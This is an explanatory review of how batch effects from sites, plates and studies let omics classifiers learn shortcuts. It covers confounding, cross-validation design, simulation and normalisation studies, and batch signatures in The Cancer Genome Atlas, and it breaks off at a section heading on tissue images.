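# Batch signatures as shortcuts in omics classifiers, and validation across studies

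## Omics measurements, batches and how classifiers are tested

An omics classifier is a statistical model that uses thousands of molecular measurements to assign a biological sample to a class, such as cancer or no cancer. The measurements may cover gene activity, chemical marks on DNA, protein levels, DNA fragments in the blood or bacteria in stool. Researchers build these models to find tumours early, distinguish tumour types or predict how long a patient will live. To show that a model works, they usually report its accuracy on some of their own samples that they held back from training.

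A classifier's reported accuracy can mislead because every sample carries traces of where, when and how it was collected and processed. If most of the patients' samples came from one hospital and most of the healthy volunteers' samples from another, a model could score well by sorting them by hospital. Reported accuracy therefore needs checking on samples collected and processed elsewhere, where it sometimes falls almost to the level of guessing. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, two classifiers that use RNA from blood platelets scored 0.55 and 0.54 in a blinded test on newly collected samples, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

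### Tables of samples and features

Whatever the molecule, the data form a table with one row per sample and one column per measured feature. In a gene expression profile, each column holds the amount of RNA that the cells had made from one gene, which gives roughly 20,000 columns for human tissue. A DNA methylation profile measures methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA that help control gene activity. It lists the share of DNA copies that carry the tag at each of up to several hundred thousand positions in the genome. Protein profiles list the abundance of hundreds or thousands of proteins in tissue or blood. A microbiome profile lists the share of each bacterial species in a community, most often in the gut. For cell-free DNA, which dying cells shed into the blood plasma, laboratories sequence the fragments and count them by region of the genome, which produces the same kind of table.

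Omics datasets have far fewer samples than measured features. In *bioLeak*, a paper describing a software package for detecting flawed validation, Korkmaz (2026) assembled ovarian cancer expression data from 14 studies. The studies had between 50 and 376 samples each, with a median of 125. Even after Korkmaz kept only the 2,000 most variable genes, a study of median size had 16 times as many genes as samples. With so many more genes than samples, very many different rules will separate the two classes in the training data, and only some of them relate to the disease.

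### Batches and their signatures

A batch is a set of samples that share processing conditions. Samples typically fall into different batches because they were measured at different times, under different conditions or in different laboratories (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2016, *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*). Samples from the same plate, site or study can each form a batch. A plate is a tray of small wells, often 96, whose samples go through the chemistry together. A site is the hospital or other institution that collected the samples. A study is a whole project, with its own recruitment and protocol and often its own laboratory. One study may use many sites and plates, so a sample belongs to several batches at once.

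Batch effects are systematic differences between batches that do not come from the biology of interest. Their size is hard to judge in ordinary data because different batches usually contain different people. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having several laboratories profile identical material, derived from cell lines of twin sisters and their parents, so any difference between two profiles of the same donor had to come from the measurement. In the uncorrected RNA data, experimental conditions separated the profiles more strongly than donor identity did. Batch effects can clearly be large, though they may not dominate in every diagnostic problem, because cell lines from one family probably differ less than a tumour differs from healthy tissue.

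Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) explain in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* that expression values are affected by the technician, the reagent lot and even the time of day. These influences shift different genes in different ways, so the common methods for putting samples on one scale usually don't remove them. The paper cites an earlier survey in which between 32.1% and 99.5% of the measured variables, depending on the dataset, varied with batch. A batch signature is the pattern across many features that identifies a sample's batch.

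Part of a site's signature may be biological. Hospitals differ in their patients' ages and diets and in which cases other doctors refer to them, and Soneson and colleagues deliberately use "batch effect" broadly enough to include such differences. Whether a difference is biological or technical hardly matters for a classifier, since it can use an age difference between two hospitals as a proxy for the diagnosis just as well as a difference in reagents.

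### Confounding

Batch effects do the most damage when batch and label are associated in the data, which statisticians call confounding. Soneson and colleagues give the example of a cancer study in which every stage III patient is a woman and every stage II patient is a man, so nobody could tell the effect of stage from the effect of sex. Confounding is partial if each batch holds both classes in unequal shares, and complete if each batch holds only one class. Yu and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with twelve samples from two groups in two batches. In the table below, the groups are cases and controls, and the middle column adds an intermediate arrangement.

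| Cases / controls | No confounding | Partial confounding | Complete confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Batch 2 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 6 |

Guessing "case" for every sample in batch 1 and "control" for every sample in batch 2 would give six correct answers out of twelve in the first arrangement, ten in the second and all twelve in the third. Under complete confounding, the data alone cannot separate batch from disease, even with more samples of the same kind.

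Complete confounding is easy to produce, for example when a research team that has profiled only patients downloads a public dataset of healthy volunteers to serve as controls. Measuring the groups being compared at different times can also produce it. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study that had reported many genes with different expression in two ethnic groups. When Akey and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that most of the measurements on European participants had been made two years before those on Asian participants, so the year of measurement was a likely source of the differences. Partial confounding is even more common. Yu and colleagues consider it almost impossible in practice to spread groups evenly over batches, and Soneson and colleagues point out that dropouts or a change in sample preparation can unbalance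 a study that began with a good design.

### Shortcuts

In machine learning, a classifier that exploits such an association is said to have learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. The word also refers to the feature the rule uses, which predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where the classifier will be used.

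Their toy example has the same structure as the batch problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or on position would have solved the task equally well. The network used position. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. A test score on pictures with the old layout could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

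Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case that is even closer to the batch problem in omics. A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the film, and because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, this was enough for a reasonably good prediction. Before the term "shortcut learning" came into use, statisticians and computer scientists had written about the same idea as dataset bias and covariate shift, and psychologists who work with animals call it unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for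 the smell of the paint.

A batch signature is the omics equivalent of the metal token, but it is harder to catch. A radiologist can see a token on a film, while a batch signature may consist of slight shifts in hundreds of columns, none of which would stand out to a person reading the table.

### Training sets, test sets and cross-validation

To estimate how a classifier will perform on new samples, researchers fit it on a training set and measure its performance on a test set not used for fitting. Few omics studies can spare many samples for testing, so most rely on cross-validation. In the usual form, random-split cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides one pooled dataset into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The reported performance is the average over the five rounds. Because the division ignores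 batches, nearly every batch has samples in both the training and test sets in each round. The association between batch and diagnosis in the training samples is therefore also present in the test samples.

Grouped cross-validation keeps all samples from a site, plate or other group on the same side of each train-test split. If the groups are whole studies and each takes a turn as the test set, this is called leave-one-study-out validation. In a harsher test, the classifier is trained on one study at a time and tested on each of the others, which gives a matrix of scores. External validation tests a finished classifier on samples from a source that had no part in its development.

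*Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing* shows how much a classifier's measured performance can depend on how the data are split. Before testing their cell-free DNA classifier, the researchers trained models without molecular data. A model given only the institution that supplied each sample predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.87 in ordinary cross-validation. Under a scheme the team designed to neutralise the effect of institution, its AUC was 0.51, with a wide confidence interval (0.28 to 0.74).

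With real molecular data the gap can be much smaller. Korkmaz used the ovarian cancer table of 2,015 samples to predict whether patients would survive three years. The same method and genes reached an AUC of 0.717 in random five-fold cross-validation and 0.682 when each study was held out in turn. The amount of training data does not explain the drop, because five-fold training uses about 1,612 samples and leaving out even the largest study leaves 1,639. Korkmaz attributes the drop to expression patterns specific to each study, which is plausible. But the scores varied across held-out studies with a standard deviation of 0.079, so 0.035 is a rough estimate of how much random cross-validation inflates the AUC. Holding out whole studies does not guarantee independent test data either. Korkmaz found more than 21,000 pairs of nearly identical profiles with one profile in the training data and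 the other in the held-out study, possibly in part because public collections contain the same patients more than once. That count depends heavily on the similarity threshold.

The right way to split the data depends on how the classifier will be used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, argue that the analyst should first decide what will be new when the classifier is used (a patient, a device, a hospital) and then hold out that unit. A random split is defensible for a test used only in the hospitals that supplied the training data, provided their mix of patients stays the same. It cannot support a claim about a new hospital, even if repeated a hundred times, because repetition only makes the estimate for the original hospitals more stable. The number of groups limits the precision of grouped validation. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, ten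 thousand images from three centres provide only three trials of transfer to a new centre.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of samples a classifier labels correctly, overstates a classifier's performance when one class is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating that share separately for each class and averaging the results. If 90 of 100 people have the disease and a classifier labels all 100 as ill, its accuracy is 90% but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

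Many classifiers produce a continuous score and are usually evaluated by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.6 and 0.1, the case scores higher in three of the four possible case-control pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, which makes it convenient for comparing cohorts, but it does not show what share of positive calls are correct, which matters in screening. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, 94% of the positive calls from a classifier with an AUC of 0.934 are correct when half the people tested are ill, and 47% are correct when one in twenty is.

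The counterpart for survival times is the C-index, or concordance index. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk died first. A pair is comparable only if it is known which patient died first. Suppose three patients died after one, two and three years, and the model had given them risks of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The model ordered two of the three pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.67.

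None of these measures protects against a shortcut. Each summarises the predictions on the test samples from a particular split, so if the batch signature helps classify those samples, all the measures rise.

### Selecting features on the whole dataset

Selecting features on the whole dataset before cross-validation also inflates accuracy in omics studies, and this error is easy to confuse with reliance on batch. Analysts often pick the features that differ most between the classes. If they include the test samples at this step, the labels of those samples influence the choice. Ambroise and McLachlan demonstrated the effect in microarray data in 2002. Baygin and colleagues give an artificial example with 60 samples, 10,000 columns of pure noise and random labels. Selecting features on all the data gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the selection inside each training set gives 51.7%,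 about what guessing would achieve.

Selecting features with the test samples included can inflate accuracy even without batch effects, because some features match the labels by chance. Those matches do not recur in new samples, even ones from the same plate. A batch signature is a real and repeatable property of the samples, so careful cross-validation does not remove it. Soneson and colleagues showed this by simulating data in which no gene differed between the two groups but batch and group coincided completely. They used nested cross-validation, with an inner loop within the training sets for choosing genes and tuning each classifier, and an outer loop for estimating error. The cross-validated error rate was zero, but the error rate on independent data was about 50%. The two problems need separate remedies, and a study can have both. Leave-one-study-out validation will still overestimate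 accuracy if somebody chose the features using data that included the held-out study.

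## How a classifier comes to use batch in place of disease

Suppose a research team processes samples from 100 cases and 100 controls in two batches. The first batch holds 80 cases and 20 controls, and the second holds 20 cases and 80 controls. Suppose also that no gene differs biologically between cases and controls, so a classifier that did not use batch differences would do no better than chance.

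A rule that calls everyone in the first batch a case and everyone in the second a control gets 160 of the 200 samples right, an accuracy of 80%. Its AUC is also 0.80. If we pick a case and a control at random, there is a 64% chance that the case comes from the first batch and the control from the second, so the case scores higher. There is a 32% chance that both come from the same batch and tie. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

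Random-split cross-validation confirms these figures, because each random fifth of the data has roughly the same excess of cases in the first batch.

A third laboratory then sends a batch of 50 cases and 50 controls, all carrying that laboratory's signature. The rule classifies all 100 samples as cases if the signature resembles that of the first batch, or as controls if it resembles that of the second. Either way, half the classifications are correct. Because cases and controls receive the same score, the AUC is 0.5.

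Holding out each of the original batches in turn would have exposed the problem, because a model trained on a single batch cannot learn differences between batches. Researchers who hold out whole hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour profiles, do so for the same reason.

### Many weak shifts add up

The classifier usually has no batch column, so it has to infer the batch from the measurements, which is easy even when each measurement alone is only weakly informative. Suppose the measured levels of 100 genes are each 0.3 standard deviations higher on average in the first batch than in the second, and vary independently within a batch. With one gene, the best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the two batch averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. This rule identifies the batch with probability Φ(0.15), or 56%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal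 distribution below z.

Adding up the 100 genes changes the picture. The shifts all add, so the sums differ by 100 × 0.3 = 30 on average. The random variation partly cancels, and the sum has a standard deviation of only √100 = 10. The two batches are therefore 3 standard deviations apart:

separation = 0.3 × √100 = 3

The halfway cut-off now lies 1.5 standard deviations from each average, so the rule classifies the batch correctly with probability Φ(1.5), or about 93%. Its diagnosis is correct for 80% of the samples whose batch it classifies correctly and for 20% of the rest. Its accuracy for the disease is therefore 0.93 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.20, or about 76%, although no gene is related to the disease. With 400 such genes, the separation would be 6 standard deviations, and the rule would almost never misclassify the batch.

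In practice the training labels give only the diagnosis, but the classifier can still learn the batch signature. Because 80% of the cases and only 20% of the controls come from the first batch, each shifted gene averages 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18 standard deviations higher in cases than in controls. With 100 samples per group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so a typical shifted gene would fail an ordinary significance test. Yet a classifier that weights each of the 100 genes by its observed difference would correctly identify the batch of further samples from the same two laboratories about 88% of the time, and the diagnosis about 73% of the time.

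A gene that the disease itself raises by 0.18 standard deviations would get the same weight as the batch-shifted gene. The data are enough to tell the two apart, because the first batch includes 20 controls and the second includes 20 cases, and only the disease gene differs between cases and controls within each batch. But ordinary training only reduces the number or size of errors on the diagnosis, and using either gene does that.

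### Correlated genes

Real genes are not independent. Genes that work together rise and fall together, so measuring the second one adds less than measuring the first. If every pair of the 100 genes has a correlation of ρ, and all of them shift in the same direction, the separation of their sum becomes

separation = 0.3 × √(100 / (1 + 99ρ))

A correlation of 0.1 between the genes reduces the separation from 3 to 0.91, because the 100 genes then provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. Adding thousands more genes would raise the separation only to 0.95. With 100 genes, the rule identifies the batch correctly 68% of the time and the disease about 61% of the time.

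This calculation makes batch look harder to learn than it often is, because it assumes that the shift runs in the same direction as the genes' shared variation. If 50 of the genes have higher readings in the first batch and 50 have lower ones, a classifier can subtract one group from the other, which cancels the shared variation but keeps the shifts. With the same correlation of 0.1, the separation is 3.16, slightly more than for independent genes. Real batch effects probably contain many such contrasts, since reagents and technicians shift different genes in different ways. The figure of 93% is an illustration, and real batches can be easier or harder to recognise.

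### Cross-validated and true error in simulated batches

Soneson and colleagues measured how much this mechanism distorts reported accuracy. They simulated data from real gene expression profiles collected in PETACC-3, a colon cancer clinical trial, so that they would know the true differences between groups. They drew samples at random, divided them into two groups of equal size, and spread the groups over two artificial batches. In some datasets no gene differed between the groups, and in others they changed the expression of a chosen set of genes in one group.

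They compared four degrees of confounding (none, intermediate, strong and full) and made ten datasets for each setting. For each dataset, they estimated the error rate by nested cross-validation, then trained a final classifier on all the training data and measured its error rate on a separate, balanced dataset without batch effects. The difference between the two error rates is the bias of the cross-validation estimate.

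The team tried four common kinds of classifier: random forests, which combine the votes of 500 decision trees; support vector machines, which separate the groups by the widest possible gap; nearest-neighbour rules, which label a sample according to the most similar training samples; and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They selected genes with the Wilcoxon test, which ranks genes by how well each one alone separates the groups, and with the lasso, which fits all genes together with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

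When no gene truly differed between the groups, the cross-validated error rate was close to the true 50% with balanced batches and fell as confounding increased, reaching zero under full confounding. The four kinds of classifier behaved similarly, so choosing a different algorithm would not have corrected the estimate. The error rate fell because more of the selected genes were affected by batch. Hardly any were when the batches were balanced, but their share grew with the confounding, fastest under the Wilcoxon test.

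Bias was milder in the datasets with real differences. When confounding was absent or intermediate, cross-validation showed no visible bias, because informative genes were available and the lasso mostly selected them. The Wilcoxon test still selected many batch-related genes, and the classifiers built from its selections performed worse. With stronger confounding, batch-related genes increasingly replaced the informative ones, and cross-validation again overestimated performance. Soneson and colleagues suspect that the lasso did better because it tends to avoid selecting several genes that carry the same information. The Wilcoxon test scores each gene separately, so it can select a whole block of correlated genes that batch has shifted together.

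They then repeated the analysis after removing the batch effect with ComBat, a widely used method that estimates a shift and a scale for each gene in each batch and adjusts the values to match. Like many analysts, they corrected the whole training dataset before cross-validation. When there were real differences and the confounding was not too heavy, the correction gave better classifiers, with more of the right genes and negligible bias. When there were no real differences, cross-validation remained too optimistic under intermediate and strong confounding.

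This happened because Soneson and colleagues had given ComBat the group labels so that it would preserve differences between the groups. When batch and group are partially confounded, some of the batch effect looks like a group difference, so ComBat preserves that too. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) warn in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that such corrections may lead to exaggerated confidence when the groups are unevenly spread over batches.

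Under full confounding, cross-validation instead overestimated the error. The labels were identical to the batches, so ComBat could not use them and made the average of every gene equal in the two groups. Cross-validation then often produced error rates far above 50%, although the same classifiers were right about half the time on independent data. For example, if a gene averages exactly zero among 100 cases after correction, and the 80 cases in a training set average +0.05, the 20 held-out cases must average −0.2. The classifier learns that high values indicate a case, but the held-out cases have low values. A cross-validation error rate well above chance can therefore be a symptom of overcorrection.

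The simulation used artificial batch effects and validation samples that had none, whereas samples from a new hospital have a batch effect of their own. The size of the bias in these datasets is therefore a poor guide to its size in a particular clinical study. The direction of the bias is more certain, because it follows from the arithmetic of the 200 samples and appeared with all four classifiers.

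### Normalisation and measured handling effects

Huang and Qin (2018), statisticians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, used measured batch effects instead of invented ones in *Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification*. They studied 192 tumours, half endometrial and half ovarian, that the centre had profiled twice for microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. In one round, a single technician processed all the arrays in one run, and the team assigned arrays to tumours by a balanced random scheme. In the other, two technicians worked in several batches and took the tumours in the order the hospital had collected them, as often happens in practice.

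The team measured every tumour twice, once carefully and once carelessly. They treated the careful profile as the tumour's biology and subtracted it from the careless profile to get the handling effect of the careless profile's array. They could then add any array's handling effect to any tumour's biology, which they call virtual re-hybridisation, to create datasets with whatever confounding they wanted.

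The training set had 64 tumours of each type. The team gave the endometrial tumours 90% of one technician's arrays and 10% of the other's, and gave the ovarian tumours the rest. The test set had 32 tumours of each type, without handling effects. Because the two cancers are easy to tell apart, the team also halved the differences between them to imitate a more typical problem, which cut the number of clearly different markers from 351 to 63. They repeated the simulation 100 times.

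Normalisation puts samples on a common scale, usually without using information about batches. Huang and Qin compared three methods. Median normalisation shifts each sample so that all have the same median. Quantile normalisation gives all samples the same distribution of values. Variance-stabilising normalisation rescales the samples and also transforms the values so that strong and weak signals have similar noise. Huang and Qin tested each method with the lasso and with PAM, which assigns a sample to the class whose average profile it most resembles. The table gives median error rates on the test set, with the range across the three normalisation methods.

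| Handling effects in the training data | PAM, not normalised | PAM, normalised | Lasso, not normalised | Lasso, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | – | 17.2% | – |
| As measured | 25.0% | 20.3–23.4% | 17.2% | 20.3–21.9% |
| Enlarged by a constant shift | 48.4% | 20.3–23.4% | 21.9% | 20.3–21.9% |
| Enlarged by rescaling | 26.6% | 20.3–23.4% | 18.0% | 19.5–20.3% |

With PAM, normalisation undid some or all of the damage. The largest recovery, from 48.4%, came after the team had enlarged the handling effects by adding one constant to every marker on half of the arrays. Median normalisation removes exactly that kind of shift, so the recovery is less impressive than it looks. The method would not remove a batch effect that raises some markers and lowers others.

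The measured handling effects hardly worsened the lasso's performance, and normalising the data made it slightly worse. Huang and Qin do not establish why. The result is consistent with the colon cancer simulations, in which the lasso was less likely to select batch-related genes. However, the handling effects in Huang and Qin's study all came from two technicians in one laboratory, and neither study shows that the result would hold for the larger differences between hospitals.

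Cross-validation on the confounded training data underestimated the error on the test set, both without normalisation and with each of the three normalisation methods. Huang and Qin think that normalisation probably compresses the variability of the training data, so that those data no longer resemble the test data. That cannot fully explain the bias, which was also present without normalisation. A simpler possible explanation is that every held-out part of the training data has the same 90/10 assignment of arrays as the rest.

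In earlier work on the same pair of datasets, Qin, Huang and Begg (2016) found that normalisation could even make the underestimate worse (*Cautionary Note on Using Cross-Validation for Molecular Classification*). Qin and Huang (2021) conclude that external validation is valid only if the analyst normalises the test data properly (*Making external validation valid for molecular classifier development*).

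### More samples and stronger regularisation

Collecting more samples from the same batches strengthens the classifier's reliance on batch. An example is the classifier that weights each of the 100 shifted genes by its observed difference between cases and controls. With 200 training samples, the weights are noisy, and the classifier correctly diagnoses about 73% of further samples from the same two batches. With 2,000 samples in the same proportions, the weights are close to their true values, which all reflect batch, and accuracy rises to 76%. In a new batch, accuracy is 50% in both cases.

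The larger study would also look more convincing, because the 95% margin of error around its accuracy would shrink from about six percentage points to two. But that margin measures only how much the result would vary with new samples from the same batches. Samples from additional batches are far more useful, provided the proportion of cases does not vary with batch in the same way there.

Regularisation keeps a model simple by penalising large weights. This stops the model from fitting accidental patterns, but it does not target a batch signature, which is repeatable. Halving all the weights and adjusting the cut-off to match leaves every classification unchanged, so uniform shrinkage does not separate batch genes from disease genes. The lasso discards most genes but keeps those that best predict the training labels, and under heavy confounding many of these are batch genes. A penalty strong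 enough to remove the batch signature completely may also remove the disease signal.

Analysts also tend to choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the pooled data, where a model that uses batch gets a better score than one that doesn't. Soneson and colleagues tuned their models this way, inside the training sets, and the bias remained. Using somewhat more regularisation than the amount selected by cross-validation may still improve performance on data from other sources, since a simpler model fits the peculiarities of its training data less closely. The analyst needs data from another source to find out how much more to use.

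### When batch does little harm

Batch effects do not always produce a shortcut. If both batches in the example held 50 cases and 50 controls, each shifted gene would have the same average in cases as in controls, so on average it would not help a classifier tell them apart. In the colon cancer simulations, the cross-validated error was close to the true error when the batches were balanced. Qin and colleagues likewise obtained an unbiased estimate when they assigned arrays evenly to the two tumour types. Soneson and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on one batch worked relatively well on another, as long as batch and outcome were not heavily confounded.

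Even a classifier trained on balanced data can have the wrong cut-off for a new laboratory, however. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on real disease genes, and its mean scores for cases and controls are 3 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, it is right 93% of the time. If a new laboratory's equipment raises every score by one standard deviation, the classifier still identifies nearly all cases but labels 31% of controls as ill, and its balanced accuracy drops to 84%. The AUC within the new laboratory stays at 0.98 because all the scores have risen by the same amount. A new cut-off would correct this drop in accuracy, but a classifier that has learned batch in place of disease needs retraining.

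A strong disease signal also limits the harm. Suppose the example with unbalanced batches now includes a real disease signal, and the classifier recognises the batch perfectly. The best classifier for the training data uses both disease signal and batch, and calls a sample a case on weaker evidence if it comes from the first batch. In a new batch with equal numbers of cases and controls, it will treat the unfamiliar signature as one of the two training batches, which biases it toward the wrong answer for half of the samples. The table shows the results for three strengths of the disease signal, again in standard deviations between the groups.

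| Disease signal | Accuracy from disease alone | Disease and batch, original batches | Disease and batch, new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 81% | 58% |
| 2 | 84% | 89% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 97% |

When the disease signal is strong, using batch as a shortcut barely changes the classifier's performance, either in cross-validation or in a new batch. When the signal is weak, the shortcut adds 12 percentage points in cross-validation, but in the new batch the classifier scores 11 points lower than it would have using the disease genes alone.

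A classifier that tells two very different tumour types apart may belong in the bottom row. Blood tests for early cancer are more likely to belong near the top, because a small tumour changes the blood only slightly. Even a strong biological signal does not guarantee that a classifier will work in other studies. Hornung, Causeur and Bernau expect prediction rules to perform worse in practice than internal validation suggests, sometimes considerably, because studies of the same condition differ in their patients as well as in their measurements.

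## Tissue source site and processing plate in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) holds molecular profiles from more than 10,000 tumours of 33 cancer types. Many teams have both trained and tested cancer classifiers on it. The tumours came from hundreds of collections, nearly all of which supplied only one cancer type, so a classifier could learn to recognise the collection instead of the cancer. Whether it does depends on how strongly the collection affected the profiles and how hard the tumours are to tell apart otherwise.

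### From hospital to sequencing centre

A tissue source site, usually a hospital, sent a piece of each patient's tumour to one of two processing centres, called Biospecimen Core Resources. These centres divided it into small volumes (aliquots) and sent them in batches to the laboratories that measured DNA, RNA and protein. Zhang, Casasent and colleagues (2024) point out in *PCA-Plus* that the hospitals may have differed in their procedures and patients, and that the two core resources sometimes used different protocols. The laboratories then added batches of their own. For RNA, they loaded the samples onto 96-well plates. *POIBM*, a paper on batch correction, distinguishes six processing batches in TCGA's expression data by sequencing machine, software pipeline and centre (North Carolina or Canada).

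Each aliquot's barcode records much of this route. The *TCGA Barcode* page of the Genomic Data Commons, which hosts the data, explains the fields using the example TCGA-02-0001-01C-01D-0182-01.

| Part of the barcode | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Project | TCGA | The Cancer Genome Atlas |
| Tissue source site | 02 | Glioblastoma (brain tumour) samples from MD Anderson |
| Participant | 0001 | First patient from MD Anderson in the glioblastoma study |
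| Sample type and vial | 01C | Solid tumour, third vial |
| Portion and analyte | 01D | First portion of the sample, DNA |
| Plate | 0182 | Place in the sequence of 96-well plates |
| Centre | 01 | Broad Institute |

The tissue source site code identifies one institution's contribution to one cancer study. Code 02 covers MD Anderson's glioblastomas, and a different tumour type from the same hospital would have a different code. The barcode has no field for the date or the core resource, although the plate number roughly indicates the date because plates are numbered in sequence.

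### Plates and time

Molania, Foroutan and colleagues (2022), in *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS*, looked for plate effects within each cancer type. They tested whether each gene's average level differed between plates, and how strongly plate was associated with the first five principal components, the directions along which the samples vary most. Both tests showed plate effects in the raw counts and in the two normalised versions that TCGA distributes. Those normalisations rescale each sample as a whole, so shifts specific to particular genes remain.

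Plate effects are hard to distinguish from time effects because TCGA's laboratories processed different plates on different dates. Molania and colleagues describe the two as completely confounded in general. The rectal cancer data, for instance, comprise 176 assays from 14 plates over four years, and the total number of RNA reads per sample differed greatly between 2010 and the later years. The team had to compare plates within each period to separate plate effects from that change. For uveal melanoma and one rare kidney cancer, the laboratories used a single plate, so no comparison is possible.

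These effects need not create a shortcut for every task. Molania and colleagues found that the main molecular subtypes were well spread across plates in the breast, colon, rectal and lung adenocarcinoma data, so recognising a plate would help little in classifying those subtypes. It would help more in classifying cancer type, because tumours of one type were often processed together.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of batch effects with an index they call the dispersion separability criterion (DSC):

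DSC = D<sub>b</sub> / D<sub>w</sub>

Here D<sub>b</sub> is the typical distance between a batch's average profile and the overall average, and D<sub>w</sub> is the typical distance between a sample and the average of its own batch. In the rectal cancer expression data, the DSC between batches was 0.356, and ComBat correction lowered it to 0.071. For comparison, the recognised molecular subtypes of glioblastoma had a DSC of 0.514 and those of ovarian cancer 0.313. Because the squares of the two distances add to the total variance, batch accounted for about 11% of the variance in rectal cancer before correction, compared with 21% for the glioblastoma subtypes and 9% for the ovarian ones.

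Some of that 11% may be due to chance. Even if batches had no effect, dividing N samples into k batches would attribute (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance to batch on average, which is 9% for ten batches of ten samples. Zhang and colleagues provide a test for this that shuffles the batch labels many times and recalculates the index each time.

### Recognising the source site from a molecular profile

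The most direct test of whether profiles reveal their source is to train a classifier to predict it. The tumours must all be of one cancer type, because otherwise the classifier can recognise the type and rule out sites that did not supply it, without detecting any trace of the site itself. *Robust metabolic transcriptional components in 34,494 patient-derived cancer-related samples and cell lines* reports 151 expression patterns across TCGA, one of which appeared to be a batch effect because source site explained 20.5% of its variation. That pattern was also specific to thymoma, a tumour of the thymus, so it may simply reflect the biology of that tissue.

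Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology*, came closest to the direct test. They used an algorithm to find 200 groups of genes whose levels depend on one another, based on 5,676 genes in 1,082 TCGA breast tumours. The algorithm gave each tumour a yes-or-no value for each group. The team then trained two classifiers, a support vector machine and XGBoost, to predict the source site from these 200 values in five-fold cross-validation. They reasoned that a high AUC would reveal a batch effect in the gene groups. They report that the groups did not predict source site to a high degree, though the article itself gives no AUC.

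That result is reassuring about the 200 groups, which Dawood and colleagues wanted to use. It is much weaker evidence about full profiles, because reducing them to 200 yes-or-no values keeps the strongest shared patterns and discards slight shifts in individual genes. No published study appears to have tried to predict source site or plate from full expression, methylation or protein profiles within one cancer type, so the evidence for a detectable signature in them is indirect.

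Some of that evidence suggests a batch signature. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MLHeatmap*, examined 511 colorectal tumours from 28 source site codes. Site explained more of the variation along the first principal component than molecular subtype did, while subtype explained more along the second. The comparison somewhat favours site, because 28 site categories will fit more of the variation by chance than four subtypes will. *Integrating Clinical and Multiple Omics Data for Prognostic Assessment across Human Cancers* reports batch effects in DNA methylation data for four of 14 cancer types (breast, endometrial, squamous lung and clear cell kidney). However, a visible split in methylation data can have another cause, such as the patients' sex, to which Zhang and colleagues traced one in the clear cell kidney data. That split shrank when they removed the sex chromosomes from the data.

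In *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?*, by contrast, principal component plots showed no gross clustering of TCGA glioblastomas by clinical centre or batch. *Functional characterization of breast cancer using pathway profiles* also reports no major batch effects in two TCGA breast cancer datasets.

These negative results do not rule out a signature that a classifier could use. In the earlier example, two equal batches differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent genes. The DSC is only 0.15, well below the 0.3 under which Zhang and colleagues regard batches as reasonably consistent, yet the best rule identifies the batch of 93% of samples. Adding more such genes improves the rule but leaves the DSC at 0.15, because the index reflects the average shift per gene. Plots of the first two principal components can also miss a signature, because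 biological differences between tumours may take up the directions of greatest variation.

A classifier could probably recognise many sites and plates from full TCGA expression profiles, because there are plate effects within cancer types and a classifier can easily combine weak shifts. Its accuracy is unknown and may well differ between cancer types and kinds of molecule.

### Direct evidence from tissue images

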